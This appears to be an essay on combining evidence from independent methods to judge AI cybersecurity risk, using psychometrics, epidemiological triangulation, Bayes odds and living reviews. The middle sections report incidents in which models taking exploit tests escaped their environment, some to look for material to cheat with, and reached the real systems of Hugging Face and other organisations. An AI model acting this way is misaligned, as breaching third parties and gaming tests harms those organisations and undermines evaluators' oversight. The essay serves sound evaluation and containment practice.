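*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, by the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. Most pairs of tests fall in between, because the independence of methods is a matter of degree.

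A score reflects the method as well as the trait. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske cite, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The ratings for courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect match), although these are different traits. For courtesy, the ratings and the test scores had a correlation of only 0.13. The children had probably formed a general opinion of each classmate and applied it to every question. Asking them again would have produced much the same opinion, which researchers could easily have mistaken for confirmation.

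Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones have a similar weakness. AISI, Epoch AI and Lyptus Research calculated the lag in different ways and got 4 to 7 months, but all three started from models' performance on set tasks. If developers tune open-weight models for such tasks, all three estimates will be too low. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

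### What a second finding adds

Bayes' rule shows how much independence matters. The odds on a claim after a new finding equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose two methods each have an 80% chance of supporting a true claim and a 20% chance of supporting a false one. Each supporting result then favours the claim by 4 to 1. Someone who starts at even odds and gets two independent supporting results ends up at 16 to 1 (4 × 4), a probability of 94%. If the second result only repeats the first, as the news stories about PromptLock repeated one announcement, the odds stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

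Readers often don't know whether two sources are independent. The table shows what happens when the second may repeat the first.

| Chance that the second finding merely repeats the first | Odds after both findings | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 25% | 8.5 to 1 | 89% |
| 50% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

A 50% chance that the second finding repeats the first removes more than half of what it would have added. The 80% and 20% are invented, and nobody knows the real figures for a cyber range or an expert panel, so this calculation is a poor way to get a probability for a real claim. It does show why it can be worth spending an afternoon finding out where a source got its information.

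### Errors in opposite directions

Surveyors have used triangulation since at least the 1600s to work out a distance they can't easily measure from others that they can. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, borrowed the word for research into the causes of disease. They set out five conditions:

- The study compares at least two approaches whose main errors are unrelated.
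- The approaches address the same causal question.
- The comparison allows for how long, and when, people were exposed to the suspected cause.
- The researchers state the main source of error in each approach.
- Where they can, they also state which way each error pushes the result, and they try to include approaches that err in opposite directions.

The last condition is the most demanding and probably the most useful. Lawlor and colleagues used it to test whether breastfeeding makes children slimmer. In Britain, better-off women are more likely to breastfeed, so their children's other advantages can look like benefits of breast milk. In the five poorer countries used for comparison, better-off women were equally or less likely to breastfeed. Longer breastfeeding was associated with lower body mass index in the British data but not in those countries. A trial of 17,046 women in Belarus,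 which successfully encouraged half of them to breastfeed more, also found no effect on the children's body mass index.

Lawlor and colleagues also used a negative control, a comparison in which a real effect is implausible. Parents of breastfed children reported fewer pigeon invasions of their homes, and this association was as strong as the one between breastfeeding and obesity. Breastfeeding can't keep pigeons out of a house, so something else produced that association, and it could also have produced the one with obesity. They concluded that breastfeeding has no meaningful effect on later body mass index.

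Fort's test of small models on repaired FreeBSD code was also a negative control, but it was added as an afterthought. Nearly any test of vulnerability discovery could include some code without known vulnerabilities from the start.

The direction of error is harder to state for many AI studies. On AISI's Zero Energy range, for example, the models looked more dangerous than they were because there was no security team, and less dangerous because the elicitation was fairly simple. Lawlor and colleagues expect some approaches to have several errors like this. A researcher who can't say which error is larger can't use the result as an upper or lower limit.

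Sharing data also makes methods less independent. Lawlor and colleagues do not count applying several statistical methods to one dataset as triangulation, because every method inherits the same measurement errors. *Evidence Triangulation in Health Research*, by Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith, describes piecing together evidence from several imperfect studies. A 2025 commentary on their work, *Triangulation in biomedical research*, warns that one misclassified outcome in the data can bias several methods in the same direction. Epoch AI's cyber index includes results from AISI's ranges, so it is only partly an independent check on AISI.

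Replication doesn't solve this. Munafò and Davey Smith argued in *Nature* in 2018 that repeating a flawed design will keep giving the same wrong answer. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (2024) recommends choosing complementary approaches before the work starts. That is better than hoping the errors in existing studies differ, but most people who study AI misuse from public evidence have to rely partly on whatever studies exist.

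### When methods disagree

If evidence from one method favors a claim by 4 to 1 and evidence from another counts against it by 4 to 1, combining them leaves the odds unchanged. This is correct only if both methods were used to study the same question.

Lawlor and colleagues give an example in which three kinds of study all found that lower blood pressure reduces heart disease, but by different amounts. Genetic studies, which compare people whose genes give them different blood pressure throughout life, found the largest effect. Studies that followed people over time found a smaller one, and drug trials found the smallest. Known errors in the follow-up studies and trials should have exaggerated their results, so differences in duration explained the smaller effects better than error did. The genetic studies covered an average of 55 years of lower blood pressure, the follow-up studies 13 and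 the trials fewer than 5. Once Lawlor and colleagues allowed for duration, the results were broadly consistent.

The two biology trials of 2026 likewise disagreed less than they seemed to, since one tested laboratory work and the other mostly written questions. But no two studies are identical, so researchers could use differences in what was measured to excuse almost any disagreement. Such an explanation is more convincing if it leads to another prediction that researchers can check. The explanation based on duration did, since it implied that the effect should grow with the number of years.

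Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of 99 sources, takes a cautious approach to evidence of different kinds. It sets out three measures of capability:

- the number of ExploitGym's 898 vulnerabilities for which a model builds a working exploit, with a best result of 157
- AISI's success rate on apprentice-level tasks, which rose from about 10% to 50% in two years
- METR's time horizon, with a doubling time of about seven months

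Siddik calls these "complementary evidence streams, not a common scale", and doesn't use them to estimate how likely a real incident is. Epoch AI puts cyber benchmarks on one scale, which is defensible because it has many models' scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks and can check how well the results fit together. Incident reports don't overlap with test scores in this way.

The review keeps incident records separate and labels their claims preliminary. One record concerns an intrusion in July 2026. OpenAI reported that models taking an ExploitGym test got onto the internet and then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material that would help them cheat. OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts, which Siddik calls "complementary, not independent" because they concern the same event.

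The other record comes from Anthropic, which reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had reached real organisations' systems, although their instructions described the exercise as an offline simulation. That is about one in 23,500, but Siddik rightly does not treat it as a frequency. The total covers runs in which internet access could have been available, and some of those models may never have had a working connection.

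Neither record is evidence of criminal misuse, since no criminal was involved, but both are relevant to test scores. A model that can leave a test and look up the answers may score higher than its skill warrants, and repeating the test in the same environment could repeat the error. Incident evidence can therefore be used to correct a capability test, even though the two aren't measured in the same units.

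Siddik's review also shows how quickly a combined study can go out of date. It describes its sources as they stood in July 2026 and uses METR's doubling time of about seven months. In November METR estimated it at 3.6 months.

### Updates between editions

Bengio and colleagues call the choice facing governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting early risks entrenching measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people unprotected. Researchers who want to keep a study current face a smaller version of this dilemma, because most ways of publishing sooner leave less time for checking.

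The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. In October, *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) described yearly publication as too slow, because important changes could occur within months and sometimes weeks. It therefore covered only the areas where the evidence had changed most, chiefly capabilities and their implications for certain risks. *Second Key Update* (International AI Safety Report, 2025) followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management.

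The updates shortened the wait for new material only modestly. The second full edition appeared in February 2026, so the first update cut the longest wait from about a year to about nine months. Even at METR's slower doubling time of 196 days, time horizons grow 2.6-fold in nine months. One update in the spring would have helped readers more than two in the autumn.

The updates appear to have had less outside checking than the 2026 edition. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts of that edition, and then an international panel, senior advisers, about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies reviewed a combined draft. The first update thanks five named people for comments and support, and the second thanks three. The international panel also gave technical feedback on the first update, and Australia's industry department lists four Australian organisations as contributors on its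 page for the International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025). A narrow update also leaves the rest of the report unchanged, so readers have to work out which older conclusions still hold.

### A rapid consultation

The National Academies' rapid expert consultation on AI and cybersecurity instead had three authors, who were responsible for its final content. A group of three can agree on a change in a day, but is more likely than a large panel to share a blind spot.

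Mythos Preview appeared while Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University and two co-authors were writing, Bliss said in an ASU News interview, *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution*. Bliss called the model a good example for thinking about both risk and assessment, and recommended continuous rapid assessments alongside slower ones.

The main conclusion depends little on any one model's score. According to the National Academies, AI will probably favour attackers in the near term because it can reduce the number of steps in their work, while defenders have to coordinate teams and change complex, running systems. That argument should stay valid longer than a benchmark result, but it is harder to test.

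### Living reviews

In medicine, some reviewers keep a systematic review current by searching for new studies at set intervals, often monthly, and revising their conclusions when the new evidence warrants it. Julian Elliott and colleagues proposed these "living" systematic reviews in 2014. The World Health Organization kept a living guideline on drugs for COVID-19 during the pandemic.

A living review can keep the search rules and quality checks of an ordinary one, so it can be checked more thoroughly than a short update. The main drawback is the extra labour, since somebody has to keep searching and outside reviewers may not have time to read every version. Frequent updates also raise the risk of false positives. If a treatment does nothing and reviewers test for an effect at the usual 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, they have about a 19% chance of at least one false positive.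 Stricter thresholds for the early tests can fix this.

Pooling trials is harder for AI than for drugs, because a drug is normally the same in every trial, whereas "AI help" meant o3 in the middle of 2025 and something much stronger a year later. Lawlor and colleagues point out that pooling results assumes every study estimates the same effect, so an average over both years would describe a system that nobody uses. A living review of uplift trials could pool the internet-only groups that did the same tasks but list the AI groups separately by model. There are too few trials for this to be much use yet.

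### Rerunning the same test

The fastest way to stay current is to rerun an existing test on each new model. UK AISI and CAISI published results for Kimi K3 a week after its launch, largely because they already had the tasks and tools.

Reusing a test saves time, but any flaw in it affects every new score. A test can also get worse with age. Bengio and colleagues' first update cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, which found that up to 35% of the text that models produced matched the benchmark word for word. The overlap was 18% on similar tasks from other benchmarks, so the models had apparently memorised some of the problems. The update also cites a finding that rephrasing questions reduced reasoning models' performance by as much as 65%.

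An easy safeguard is to rephrase some of the questions each time and add a few new ones. If a model does much worse on these, its score on the original test probably overstates its skill. Testers should keep part of the old test unchanged so they can still compare new models with earlier ones.

### An order of work for a small team

Suppose three people with access only to public systems and published evidence want to advise small companies about a new open-weight model. They could work in the following order. Some of the steps have good evidence behind them, but the sequence as a whole is a judgement based on mistakes in earlier studies, not on a trial of different sequences.

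The team should fix its question by writing down which system, user, task and comparison it means. For example, "How much more often does a novice find a planted flaw in a small program with Kimi K3.1 Pro than with an ordinary scanning tool?" is narrow enough to test, while "Is Kimi K3.1 Pro dangerous?" is too vague. The evidence for this step is strong. In much of the argument over Mythos Preview, people confused finding vulnerabilities with exploiting them, and better data alone would not have ended the dispute. The team should also write down which way it expects each method to err before it has results to explain.

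For each result, the team should record the exact model version, the harness, the token limit, the number of attempts and the date. The confusion over Mythos Preview's two checkpoints is good evidence that this is needed. The team can keep a copy of the weights if the model is open-weight, and should at least save every output if it is hosted.

The team should trace each claim it plans to cite to its origin, finding out who made the observation and how. In December, for instance, several articles reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Mythos 5, but they all relied on AISI's tests, so they count as one finding. The withdrawn claim that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks supports this step, because anyone who looked up its sources could have found the problem. How to treat a claim that nobody can trace is more a matter of judgement, but it seems reasonable to list it separately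 and not let it affect the conclusion.

Tracing should come before testing because it is cheaper and the team may find that someone has already run the test it planned.

**Test.** Small teams often run too few attempts. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). If it fails all thirty, the upper limit is about 10%. At $50 an attempt, close to AISI's estimate for a full-length run with GLM-5.2, thirty attempts cost $1,500. The team should include a comparison without AI and a negative control, such as a program with no known flaws. The choice of harness and token limit is partly a matter of judgement, so at least two harnesses are worth trying.

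The July intrusion is a good reason to isolate test environments carefully. Siddik recommends listing and checking every route out of the environment before a run, recording which targets the model may touch, and making sure somebody can stop the run. A team that can't take these precautions should rely on other people's published tests.

**Expert judgement should come last.** Experts can estimate things that the team can't test, such as how many criminals would bother to use the model. They should see the evidence first, because their experience may be with older systems. The forecasters who expected AI to match a top team of virologists only after 2030 might have done better if they had seen recent test results. But evidence can also anchor people, as Murray and colleagues warned. A sensible compromise is to show experts the results without the team's conclusion, and to collect written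 estimates before any discussion.

The case for putting this step last is weaker than the case for tracing claims. An expert might have told the team at the start that it was testing the wrong part of an attack. A short conversation with experts about the question, before they give any estimates, would reduce that risk and take little time.

**A result needs an expiry date.** If a capability doubles every D months, and the advice stays sound until the capability has grown by a factor of k, the result lasts D × log₂(k) months. Suppose a team finishes testing on 1 December 2026 and its advice stays sound until the model's time horizon has doubled. The result then expires in mid-March 2027 using METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, or in late April using AISI's 4.7 months. There is solid evidence that a date is needed, but the exact date is a judgement, because researchers have repeatedly revised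 the doubling times and the team's task may not follow either trend.

A result should expire early after some events, such as the release of a much stronger open-weight model or the withdrawal of a paper the team relied on. Different findings can also have different expiry dates, and a baseline measured without AI should last longest.
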